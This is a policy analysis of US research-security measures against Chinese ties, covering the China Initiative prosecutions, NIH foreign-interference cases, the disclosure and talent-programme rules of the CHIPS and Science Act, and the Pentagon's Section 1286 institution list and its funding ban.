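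The ruling depended on when Tao filled in the form. The university had submitted his last two federal proposals in October and December 2017, and the agencies had funded both before he filled it in. No other proposal was pending then or later, so the blank section could not have influenced a funding decision. Prosecutors pointed out that the agencies suspended the grants when the allegations came out. Moritz answered that the agencies had reacted to the indictment, and that "the government may not manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime". In dissent, Judge Mary Briscoe argued that Tao's time commitments mattered to the agencies because they were funding his research at the time.

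The majority assumed that Tao's statement was false and decided only that it was not material. A professor who left the same job off a proposal still under review could have lost the case. The government could close this gap fairly easily by requiring researchers to report changes to the funder while a grant is running.

Prosecutors had more success against Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department and is not of Chinese descent. In 2011 Lieber agreed to become a "strategic scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology and through it joined the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese state scheme for recruiting scientists abroad. The Fiji Times' *Ex-Harvard professor sentenced to 6 months house arrest* puts the agreed pay at up to $50,000 a month plus living expenses. Joining the program was not a crime, but Lieber denied taking part when asked by the Defense Department and the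 NIH, which had awarded him $15 million in grants. Inside Higher Ed reports that he also left about $200,000 of income off his tax returns.

In December 2021 a jury convicted Lieber on all six counts: two of lying to federal authorities, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a foreign account. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in prison, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine, and ordered him to pay the tax due. Lieber later took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

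Lieber had lied in answer to direct questions from the federal government, and none of the six counts required a jury to decide what a funder loses when a professor has a second job. His conviction therefore did little to support the fraud theory that failed against Hu and Tao. All four defendants worked in chemistry or engineering, not machine learning, and prosecutors did not charge a joint paper as the offence in any of the cases. Papers could also help the defence, since some of Hu's named both universities and he had listed them in his annual reports to Tennessee. The lead FBI agent had not read all of those reports.

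### How many cases, and who chose them

Guo, Aloe and Hao published the fullest count of the prosecutions, a database, in MIT Technology Review in December 2021. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by then. The largest group of cases concerned what the reporters called research integrity, mostly failures to disclose. Smith and Pilz cite the reporters' finding that many of these cases had no clear link to national security.

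The conviction figure makes the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The Justice Department's own figures for academics were not much better, with 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions by September 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times. Wray had told Congress that April that the FBI had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases that led back to the Chinese government. Most of those cases probably had nothing to do with universities, so the 2,000 figure is not evidence of crime among professors, and the small number of academic prosecutions does not show that the investigations were baseless.

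The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so it is difficult to say how it selected them. Its public list was incomplete, and it removed some cases after the reporters asked about them. The Hu and Tao investigations both started from suspicions of espionage that proved unfounded, rather than from a funder's complaint. The lead agent in Hu's case suspected that Hu belonged to the Thousand Talents Program, and believed Hu's denial in April 2018 but kept investigating. The agent also testified to having had to read up on NASA grants after Hu mentioned them.

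The ethnic imbalance among defendants is harder to interpret than critics sometimes suggest. A programme focused on China will mostly find people with ties to China, and some of the defendants were alleged hackers or officers living there. To show bias, one would want to compare their treatment with that of people of other backgrounds who had hidden similar appointments, but nobody has that comparison.

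The closest substitute is Andrew Chongseh Kim's study of a sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act prosecutions from 1997 to 2015, which sorted defendants by name. According to Smith and Pilz's summary, defendants with Chinese names were about twice as likely as those with Western names never to be convicted of espionage or another serious crime. If convicted of espionage, they received sentences more than twice as long on average. The sentencing gap could partly reflect more serious conduct, since the Act treats theft for a foreign government as a separate offence. More serious conduct would not explain the gap in convictions, which suggests that investigators were bringing weaker cases against people with Chinese names years before the Initiative.

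### The end of the programme and its return without a name

Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the programme and ended it on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. But he said that grouping the cases under one heading had helped create "a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct related to China, or viewed people with family ties to the country differently. He also cited scientists' complaints that the grant cases were having a chilling effect on research.

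The department kept its espionage, hacking and export control work and moved it into a strategy covering several hostile states, though Olsen said China still stood apart. Under the new approach, the National Security Division would supervise academic research cases. It would consider the evidence of intent and materiality, and any connection to national or economic security, before choosing among criminal, civil and administrative action. A researcher who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission and settled the matter with the funder would have a good argument against prosecution.

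Existing cases continued. Tao went on trial the following month, and Olsen's name is on the government's appeal brief defending the last conviction. The law firm Dechert titled its client note on the speech *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022).

Some Republicans in Congress also wanted to bring back the name. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" (for Chinese Communist Party) in the Justice Department. The Senate did not take up the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

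Investigations seem to have increased without a new statute. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that the Boston lawyer Robert Fisher, speaking at a panel in June 2026, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Fisher's clients included people who had been searched at home or stopped at the border, though most investigations had not led to charges. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that lawyers and civil rights advocates believe the administration has rebuilt the programme without its formal name. Fisher, who represented Gang Chen, is well placed to notice a change, but his caseload does not show how many investigations there are nationally. Because there have been few indictments, there is also no public list from which to build a new database.

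### What it did to researchers and their collaborations

National counts of joint papers cannot separate the effect of the prosecutions from everything else that changed after 2018. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) tries to isolate that effect by following individual Chinese researchers through Scopus, a large database of publications. It compares researchers who had worked with Americans before the Initiative with researchers whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere, and measures how the gap between the two groups changed after 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in Chinese research funding.

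After the initiative's launch, the researchers with American ties moved away from US co-authors and towards more basic research. The average quality of their publications and co-authors fell relative to the comparison group. These declines were larger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prosecutions. The NIH was making its own administrative inquiries in the same years, and the US government tightened visas for some Chinese students in 2020. Both would have affected researchers with American partners more than those with European ones. The study is best read as an estimate of the combined effect of US actions against research ties with China after the Initiative began. The effect on machine learning could also differ from the average, since researchers can share code and models without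 a visit or a joint grant.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022. About 72 percent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now wanted to avoid applying for them.

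Those figures probably overstate the average mood. Worried people have more reason to answer such a survey, and the fieldwork took place while the Lieber verdict and the Chen dismissal were in the news. There was also no earlier survey to compare it with. Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on more than 200 million papers to track moves between countries, and found a steady rise in scientists of Chinese origin returning from the United States to China. Good jobs in China account for some of that rise.

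The answer about grants matters most for research security, because the federal funder can no longer monitor a professor who gives up its money and continues the Chinese collaboration on company funds. Where professors reacted this way, the prosecutions weakened the system they were meant to enforce.

### Deterrence and disclosure

Defenders of the Initiative point to real thefts. Olsen cited four recent espionage prosecutions involving China, and Chinese government agents caught stealing semiconductor technology and seeds developed for pharmaceutical use. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* also acknowledges that some of the guilty verdicts were clear cases of economic espionage. Most critics don't dispute this but object to grouping such cases with those about professors' paperwork. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging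 Technology, argued that lumping Lieber's case in with espionage "does more harm than good".

The main argument for the academic cases is deterrence. Funders need to know about a second full-time job to judge whether an applicant has time for the project and whether someone else is already paying for it. For decades the NSF asked for this information but hardly checked it, so a few prosecutions could plausibly have taught thousands of professors to take the forms seriously. Whatever one thinks of the charges against Tao, his conduct shows that the concern was real. On this view, researchers who report everything lose nothing, because they have made no false statement.

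Researchers could comply easily only if they knew what to report, and in these years many did not. Hu's university told its professors that the NASA rule did not cover them. Prosecutors spent a year pursuing Chen before deciding that they could not prove the omissions mattered to the grant. When the rules are that unclear, a cautious person avoids lawful work as well. Smith and Pilz quote a researcher who had given up on commercialising a potentially lifesaving medical technology because of the risk of trouble with the federal government.

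The critics' argument is stronger for the period up to 2022, mainly because deterrence needs a rule that people can follow. Clearer forms and a safe way to correct old mistakes would address much of their objection. In his speech, Olsen left primary responsibility for research integrity and security with the funding agencies.

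## Disclosure rules at NIH and under the CHIPS and Science Act

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, handled undeclared foreign ties mostly through universities rather than courts. On 20 August 2018, its director, Francis Collins, warned American research institutions in an open letter that foreign entities were systematically trying to influence NIH-funded researchers and peer reviewers. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also reminded the institutions of a long-standing duty to disclose sources of research support. NIH staff then began contacting universities about individual scientists.

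Universities formally hold NIH grants, so the agency directed its questions to them. A university could investigate and discipline the scientist under its own rules. NIH could suspend the grant, demand money back or drop the scientist as a peer reviewer. None of these steps required a jury trial. Lauer (2021) explained in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* that the agency acted because scientists had hidden foreign jobs, talent awards and research grants, which in some cases led NIH to pay for duplicate projects.

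### What happened to the scientists

NIH has received allegations about 721 scientists since 2017, according to *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026). It closes most allegations without contacting the university (NIH testimony, 2025). By 12 June 2026, it had contacted institutions about 273 scientists, and China was the country of concern in 243 of those cases.

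Of the 273 scientists, 122 resigned or lost their jobs and universities excluded another 57 from NIH grants, so about two thirds stopped doing NIH-funded work. NIH found at least one serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant, talent award or financial interest, in 236 cases, and no violation in ten. Only three scientists, including Charles Lieber, were convicted of crimes. The government recovered or reached agreement on $39.6 million in 55 cases, 49 of them without the Justice Department.

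NIH's record looks much better than the prosecutors' record in the China Initiative, but the two are hard to compare. NIH was applying its own grant rules and did not need to prove criminal intent. It also judged its own cases, and the 86 percent rate of serious violations excludes the 448 scientists whose universities it never contacted.

The figures from Valdez and colleagues also allow a comparison by how each case began.

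| Who raised the concern | Cases | Serious violation | Resigned or lost job | Removed from NIH grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 81% | 35% | 62% |
| The university itself | 85 | 88% | 54% | 69% |
| FBI | 53 | 96% | 55% | 68% |

Scientists reported by their own universities lost their jobs more often than those identified by NIH staff, probably in part because universities tended to report after an internal investigation had already found against the scientist. Even so, these numbers would not reassure a researcher who has an old omission to correct. New cases peaked in 2019 and have declined since, and universities' own reports make up a growing share of them.

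### The effect on researchers with Chinese collaborators

The inquiries also seem to have affected scientists whom NIH never investigated. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of American life scientists who headed laboratories: 35,140 who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had published with foreigners in those years but had no Chinese co-authors up to 2018. It used difference-in-differences, as did the study of Chinese researchers after the China Initiative, and took 2019 as the first year in which the inquiries could affect publications.

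In the simplest comparison, the logarithm of citations to papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, fell after 2018 by 0.88 in the comparison group and by 0.97 in the group with Chinese ties. Both fell steeply because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The difference of 0.09 is a relative loss of about 9 percent for the group with Chinese ties. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimated a loss of about 10 percent.

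The number of papers by scientists with Chinese ties fell by only about 2 percent relative to the comparison group. These scientists had averaged about six PubMed papers a year, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer paper every eight years. They did not make up for lost Chinese collaborations by working more with scientists in other countries.

The citation result is harder to interpret because Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them. Chinese researchers were also citing American work less in general during these years, and scientists with Chinese co-authors probably had more readers in China to lose. Some of the 10 percent drop could therefore reflect fewer citations from China rather than a change in the American scientists' work.

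The comparison also does not isolate the effect of NIH's actions. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative ten weeks after Collins's letter, and the pandemic began a little over a year later. The gap opened in 2019, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation. But the losses were more closely associated with how much a field collaborated with China than with how much it depended on NIH funding, and universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than others. Both findings suggest a general change in climate, of which the NIH letters were one part.

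Twelve interviews give some idea of what that change involved. Two scientists had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them almost completely closed the laboratory. Others had not been investigated but were reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners. They knew they could legally keep both the grant and the collaboration, but thought any reporting mistake would bring intense scrutiny.

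The study is only indirect evidence about machine learning, because life scientists often depend on a partner's equipment or samples, whereas a machine learning collaborator may need only a shared code repository. For the publications of the study's life scientists outside PubMed, the estimated citation loss ranged from 2 to 7 percent depending on the method, and the smallest estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

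### How disclosure became law

NIH had relied on its own grant terms, which differed from those of other funders. In 2018 most agencies did not ask applicants about non-financial conflicts, such as a promise to spend three months a year in a foreign laboratory. Congress and the White House set common rules in three steps.

On 1 January 2021 Congress enacted section 223 of the annual defence act, which applies to every federal agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research. Under *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the U.S. Code, applicants must disclose the amount, type and source of all current and expected research support, certify that the answer is complete, and agree to update it when the agency asks. "Support" includes resources without monetary value and in-kind help that requires a commitment of the researcher's time, such as office space, equipment or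 students.

Two weeks later President Trump signed NSPM-33, which required agencies to standardise their forms and look for conflicts of commitment. These are obligations to one employer or funder that clash with obligations to another, including promises to share a funder's unpublished results or withhold information from a university. It also required institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run research security programmes, and barred federal research staff from foreign government talent schemes.

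In August 2022 Congress wrote many of these policies into law through the CHIPS and Science Act, which is better known for subsidising semiconductor factories.

| Section | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 10631 | Researchers must disclose any foreign talent programme. Agencies may not fund a proposal if a key researcher on it belongs to a malign one. |
| 10632 | Researchers must certify when they apply, and every year of the award, that they do not belong to a malign programme. |
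| 10633 | Agencies may demand copies of foreign contracts and act on certain conflicts they find there. |
| 10634 | Researchers must complete research security training within a year before applying. |
| 10636 | Companies on the Section 1260H list may not take part in certain technology programmes. |
| 10637 | Agencies may not target or stigmatise people by race, ethnicity or national origin. |
| 10339A | The NSF may not fund a university that has an agreement with a Confucius Institute, unless it grants a waiver. |
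| 10339B | Universities with NSF grants must report financial support from China and other countries of concern each year. |

Most of these provisions apply to a "covered individual", whom the U.S. Code defines as someone who contributes substantively to the project and whom the agency designates as covered. The common forms call this person a "senior/key person". In practice, the term covers lead researchers but usually not their doctoral students, who write much of the code and many of the papers in machine learning.

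Section 10636 is unusual because it depends on who the partner is. It bars listed companies, which now include Alibaba and Baidu, from receiving or participating in awards, but only those from the NSF's technology directorate and two other technology schemes. Congress did not specify whether Alibaba would be participating in an award if one of its employees co-wrote a paper with a grant holder.

Under section 10339B, a university with NSF grants must report the total it has received from any source linked to a country of concern if that total is $50,000 or more. NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) counts equipment time, research data and training as gifts. If a company in Hangzhou gave a university $30,000 of computing time and $25,000 for a workshop in the same year, the university would report both. A family's tuition payments for its own child do not count, but a scholarship from a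 Chinese foundation can. A university with nothing to declare must still file a report.

The older rule, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2026), covers gifts and contracts from any foreign country but starts at $250,000 a year from a single source. The NSF rule covers much smaller sums, but only from a few countries. Neither rule requires a university to refuse the money, and neither applies to a joint paper that came with no financial support.

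### The test for a malign talent programme

Section 10638 of the CHIPS and Science Act defines a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" as any "program, position, or activity" that meets both parts of a test. The definition is broader than the name suggests and is not limited to programs like the Thousand Talents Program, which have a government sponsor and a list of members.

The researcher must receive some kind of benefit from a foreign state or a body based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country, in exchange for at least one of nine things:

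1. passing on, without authorisation, non-public information that belongs to a US body or comes from federally funded work;
2. having to recruit other researchers or trainees;
3. taking a job or founding a laboratory or company abroad in breach of the federal award's terms;
4. being unable to leave the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
5. taking on work that limits the researcher's capacity for the federal project or substantially duplicates it;
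6. having to win money from the sponsoring government's funding agencies for the foreign organisation;
7. having to leave the US university or funder out of a paper's acknowledgements, against their rules;
8. having to hide the arrangement from the university or funder;
9. having a conflict of interest or commitment that the award's terms forbid.

The arrangement must also be sponsored by a body based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by a foreign university or talent programme on the Pentagon's Section 1286 lists, wherever it is based. A body in one of those four countries qualifies whether or not the government is behind the arrangement.

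Every Chinese university therefore meets the sponsor condition. The benefit condition is also easy to meet, because Congress included honorific titles, free travel and career opportunities as well as money. For a researcher with a Chinese appointment, whether the definition applies depends almost entirely on the nine points. Fuzhou University drafted a full-time contract for Franklin Tao, who already had a full-time job in Kansas. A contract like that would very probably meet points 5 and 9.

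Ordinary co-authorship falls well outside the definition of a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, because two people who write a paper together usually have no sponsor giving one of them a benefit in return for an obligation. Section 10632 of the Act also prevents agencies from using their talent-programme policies to ban publishing uncontrolled scientific information, joining open and reciprocal research projects, or advising a foreign student.

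The protection does not cover activities funded, organised or managed by an institution or programme on the Section 1286 lists. A joint project run by a listed university therefore loses the protection, but it counts as malign only if it meets the full test.

A harder case arises when a Chinese laboratory gives an American professor free time on its computing cluster in return for early access to the professor's code. If a federal grant paid for the code and the professor had no permission to share it, the arrangement could meet point 1, even though both sides might consider it a normal collaboration. An exchange of drafts between co-authors with no other benefit would not meet it.

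### One applicant's forms

Suppose an assistant professor of computer science applies for an NSF grant to study how small language models can generate their own training tasks. The professor has written two papers with a researcher at Tsinghua University and holds an unpaid visiting post there. The post comes with a title and a desk, and the professor spends a few weeks in Beijing most summers.

Before applying, the professor must complete research security training. The NSF has required this since 2 December 2025, and accepts a short online module that NIH and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Agriculture also recognise. The topics include cybersecurity, international collaboration and disclosure.

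The biographical sketch, one of two common forms that the NSF released for all agencies in November 2023, requires applicants to list every titled position they have held outside their main employer in the past three years. NSF expressly includes unpaid, visiting and honorary positions. These rules remove much of the uncertainty that surrounded Anming Hu's part-time post in Beijing.

The Tsinghua papers may appear on the same form as evidence of the professor's qualifications. Applicants choose which products to include, and NSF's *Common Form for the Biographical Sketch* allows them to shorten a list of authors with "et al.", so the Tsinghua co-author's name might not appear there. It should appear on a separate list of collaborators. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *National Science Foundation* guide, the agency uses that list to manage reviewer selection, so that an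 applicant's friends don't review the proposal.

The second common form covers current and pending support. Co-authorship does not belong there, because a co-author is not a resource. The desk probably does, since the definition includes office space that comes with a commitment of time. If Tsinghua also pays a doctoral student to work on the professor's research, the student's help may count as an in-kind contribution. In machine learning, it is often hard to tell whether a student in Beijing is a co-author or a supplied resource, so a cautious professor would ask the university's grants office.

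The professor then certifies that the information is "current, accurate, and complete" and that "I am not a party to a malign foreign talent recruitment program". To sign honestly, the professor needs to have read the Tsinghua appointment letter. A letter that offers a title and a desk and asks for a seminar is fine. If it also requires the professor to recruit students for Tsinghua's programme, it probably meets the test, because the title is a benefit and recruitment is point 2. The university certifies, among other things, that the professor has completed the training and knows about the rule on talent programmes, and it must be able to produce the letter if the NSF asks.

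After the award, the professor must certify every year whether they belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. The NSF currently requires this of lead investigators and co-leads and plans to extend it to all key researchers. Its conditions in force since 31 July 2026 also include an article on disclosing support that was missing from the application (NSF, 2026). Whenever the professor submits another proposal, they must have completed the training recently.

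Rutgers' *Pre-award and Post-award Disclosure Resource Guide* (2026) has researchers report new research support in annual project reports but list appointments only on the biographical sketch. A professor who accepted a purely honorary title in Beijing after winning a grant might therefore not declare it to the NSF until the next proposal, although the university may ask sooner.

An NIH applicant now faces much the same process. NIH (2026) adopted the common forms for applications due on or after 25 January 2026, though UConn (2026) notes that the agency accepted the old ones through May. It has required the training certification since 25 May. NIH has also published a matrix showing when it will question a foreign tie and when it will require changes. The universities it contacted in 2018 did not have this guidance.

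### What happens after a false answer

The penalties in section 223 apply only to a knowing failure to disclose, so they do not apply if the professor leaves out the Tsinghua post by accident. If the professor knowingly omits support, the agency can reject the application, end the award, stop funding the professor or start proceedings to bar them from all federal grants. It can also alert other agencies through a shared database and refer the matter to its inspector general or to law enforcement.

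The university has more protection than the researcher. An agency may penalize the university this way only if the university failed to tell the researcher about the rules, knew of the omission and did nothing before applying, or is under the researcher's control. Universities therefore have good reason to train their staff and pass on what they know.

A false certification can also lead to prosecution or a civil suit. The *Common Biographical Sketch* form cites the criminal laws on false statements and false claims, and the False Claims Act. Under that Act, the government can sue anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim, and recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. A private whistleblower can bring the suit and keep a share of the proceeds.

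"Knowingly" here includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a professor who signs the certification without opening the appointment letter is taking a risk. If the NSF paid out $600,000 and a court treated the whole grant as the loss, the damages alone could reach $1.8 million. The university submits the claims for payment, so it is often the defendant. The three civil settlements in the NIH cases were with institutions, two with the Van Andel Research Institute and one with the Cleveland Clinic, which paid more than $7 million.

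The new certifications also make a case like Franklin Tao's easier to prosecute. Tao won on appeal because he made his false statement on a university form when no federal funding decision was pending. A grant holder who now joins a malign programme and denies it in the annual certification makes the false statement to the agency while it is still paying the grant. Prosecutors would still have to show that the answer could have affected a decision, but the ban on participants in such programmes would make that fairly easy.

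### Safeguards against discrimination

Congress required agencies to apply these rules without targeting people by race, ethnicity or national origin. *Research Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the five agencies that provide over 94 percent of federal funding for outside research. It identified five possible safeguards, which the agencies had adopted unevenly.

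| Agency | Written review processes | Usable data on race | Several levels of review | Staff training on bias | Leaders' public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Partly | No | Yes | In development | No explicit statement |
| Energy | Partly | No | Yes | In development | Yes |
| NASA | Partly | No | Yes | No | No explicit statement |
| NIH | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NSF | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

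None of the five agencies had checked whether its safeguards worked. GAO recommended that all of them do so, and that NASA and the NSF write down how they deal with risky ties that a researcher has properly disclosed. NASA and NIH agreed. The NSF said it would consider the advice, and the Defense Department did not comment. The Energy Department objected that it had designed its process to prevent discrimination, but that does little to show whether the process works.

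GAO could analyse outcomes only at NIH. Most of the 657 allegations there from 2017 to 2024 concerned Asian researchers, and 570 involved China. But the proportion of cases with serious violations did not differ significantly by race, and GAO found no sign of discrimination in the outcome data.

If NIH had investigated Asian researchers on weaker evidence than other researchers, more of their cases should have ended without a finding of wrongdoing. Andrew Chongseh Kim found that pattern in espionage prosecutions, but GAO did not find it at NIH.

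The comparison still has gaps. GAO counted a case as "no violation" when NIH had not contacted the university, so the result depends partly on which cases NIH chose to pursue. The data also omit researchers who hid a post in a country such as Germany and were never reported. If staff looked harder for Chinese affiliations than for others, the violation rates among the people they found could still be equal.

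Accused researchers also have trouble defending themselves. Agencies mostly deal with the university, and people GAO interviewed said a university may put its relationship with the funder ahead of protecting a professor. NIH officials said individuals could appeal without going through their employer, but none had done so. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

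### Ties and content

Disclosure is an effective way to reveal ties. A funder that knows about the Tsinghua post can ask how many weeks it takes, whether a Chinese grant already pays for the same experiments, and who owns the results. It can also check the answers. NIH staff identified about half of the cases the agency took to universities, mostly by comparing grant documents with published papers. Co-authoring a paper breaks no rule, but an affiliation listed on the paper can expose a post that the author left off a disclosure form. This gives someone with an undisclosed post a reason to leave the affiliation off the paper.

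The Congressional Research Service finds that neither the 2021 act nor NSPM-33 gives agencies a common standard for deciding when a declared relationship is a security problem. In practice, agencies have concentrated on failures to disclose, which are easier to judge. The Pentagon's list of threatening talent programmes is of limited help because it has only five entries. Republican staff of a House committee called it "wildly underinclusive".

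Under section 10633, after reading a researcher's foreign contracts, an agency may replace the researcher or cut the award if the obligations interfere with the funded work or duplicate it. An obligation that does neither gives the agency no ground to act under this section, even if the research would be very useful to China. The agency must prove its allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not.

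The content of the research has almost no role in these disclosure rules. A professor with ties to Tsinghua would give the same answers about them whether the proposal was about forecasting crop yields or models that train themselves. Program officers know the subject from reading the proposal, and the NSF separately reviews some projects for security risks, but nothing on the common forms connects the foreign tie to the subject. An agency can learn from these disclosures that someone working on self-improvement research has a partner in Beijing, but not whether the joint work is a harmless benchmark or a major advance.

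Full disclosure largely protects researchers from prosecution, but declaring a Chinese partner may make a grant harder to win. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave US policymakers and US-based scientists research proposals that were identical except for the location of a key collaborator. Both groups were less willing to give unconditional support when the collaborator was in China rather than Germany. This difference was similar across scientific fields, which suggests that respondents were reacting more to the country than to any risk in the research.

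## The Pentagon's list of foreign institutions and its university audits

The Pentagon uses the Section 1286 list to judge foreign partners by institution instead of by country. The list is named after a section of the defence policy act for fiscal 2019. Congress later attached a funding ban to it, and in August 2026 the Pentagon used it to make 30 American universities review their foreign ties.

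### From a warning to a funding ban

Congress has often revisited Section 1286 in its annual defence authorisation acts. The Association of American Universities (AAU) describes this history in *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

| Act for fiscal year | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Told the Pentagon to work with universities on protecting defence research and to publish a list of Chinese institutions |
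| 2021 | Required lists of talent programmes and of institutions in several countries, including China and Russia |
| 2024 | Required notice to anyone suspected of knowingly dealing with a listed body, an appeals procedure and yearly certification of compliance |
| 2025 | Ordered periodic checks of research awards and banned funding for certain joint research |
| 2026 | Extended the ban |

The Pentagon can list a foreign institution on either of two grounds. The first is "problematic activity", which the University of Alabama in Huntsville's notice *Department of Defense Strengthening Efforts to Counter Unwanted Foreign Influence* describes as behaviour that makes the misappropriation of Pentagon-funded research, breaches of research integrity or foreign government interference more likely. The second is that the institution operates under the direction of its country's military or intelligence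 services, which requires no misconduct towards an American laboratory. The current list, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out in July 2026 despite its title. It gives each institution's name and country but not the reason for listing it.

AAU dates the first public list to July 2023. That year Congress considered keeping Pentagon research money from listed institutions but chose a review by the department's inspector general instead, according to AAU's *FY24 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2023). A year later, Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 barred the Pentagon from awarding a university a grant or contract "for the specific purpose" of conducting fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution, according to Legilist's summary, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National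 Defense Authorization Act*.

The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Science and Technology can waive the ban for a project if the waiver serves national security. The department must then notify the House and Senate armed services committees within 30 days of the award. Its annual report to Congress must justify each waiver and describe the partners, the technology, the project's length and its intellectual property terms, according to AAU.

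The ban needs regular renewal. According to Legilist, the original version applied to fiscal 2025 money, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes Section 215 of the next act as a one-year extension. The Pentagon, however, dates the prohibition from fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would extend the ban again.

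Congress has turned down several harsher versions. In 2024 the House wanted to cut off Pentagon money to universities that had contracts with entities of concern in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless they obtained a waiver, but negotiators dropped the provision. The following year they dropped a similar Senate proposal and a House proposal that would have barred lead researchers on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years.

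University groups supported the milder ban. AAU had asked Congress to include the 2026 extension. AAVMC (2025), an association of veterinary medical colleges, welcomed a rule based on a list that universities already consult.

### What counts as collaboration

Suppose a professor at the University of Illinois has an Army grant for research on robot learning and writes a paper with a lecturer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is on the list. The paper would be covered under some descriptions of the ban but not others.

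1. Under the wording of Section 238 that Legilist summarises, what matters is the purpose of the award. If the proposal named the Shanghai lecturer as a partner, the Pentagon could not fund it without a waiver. If the two met at a conference a year later, the award had a different purpose.
2. The Pentagon says it may not use any funds for fundamental research that "involves collaboration with" a listed institution, or that uses its equipment. On this description, the professor's student could not spend grant-funded hours on the joint paper, whenever the collaboration began.
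3. AAU and AAVMC describe a ban on funding researchers who receive support from a listed institution. The paper by itself would not matter, but a paid visiting post in Shanghai would.

It is also unclear whom the ban covers. The Senate's draft included anyone employed by a listed institution. The Pentagon says the ban extends to "all employees of such institutions", which Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, takes to mean employees of the American university. Under the Senate's wording, a doctoral student at a listed university in Shanghai who is not on its payroll may fall outside the ban.

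Few professors will want to test these distinctions, because the Pentagon also warns that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution is "a compliance risk" and may hurt their eligibility for federal funding. The warning also covers work that the Pentagon doesn't fund. After the July update, the University of Illinois told its researchers to use "extreme caution" with formal or informal collaborations, data sharing and visiting scholars from listed institutions. This advice covers much more than the ban does on any of the three readings, and professors there are likely to follow it.

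### Which AI universities are on the list

The Pentagon's update of 23 July 2026 added more than 25 institutions to its list, bringing the total to 130 in China, Russia and Iran. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* counts 88 of them in mainland China. According to Kharon, the first lists consisted mainly of universities with close ties to the defence industry, along with a few military academies. The Pentagon then added dozens of service academies and defence laboratories, and began adding civilian universities in 2025. The July update added Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Shandong universities.

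Coverage of the institutions that matter in AI is uneven.

| Treatment on the July 2026 list | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Whole university listed | Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan, University of Science and Technology of China, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang, Xi'an Jiaotong, Sun Yat-sen, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications |
| One centre or laboratory listed | Tsinghua (a centre for security and strategy), Huazhong University of Science and Technology (an image-processing laboratory) |
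| Not listed | Peking, Zhejiang, Nanjing, all universities in Hong Kong |

Tsinghua's computer scientists are almost certainly outside the ban, because the Pentagon lists a university by name when it means to cover the whole institution. Xidian University, for example, appears under its own name as well as through two of its laboratories.

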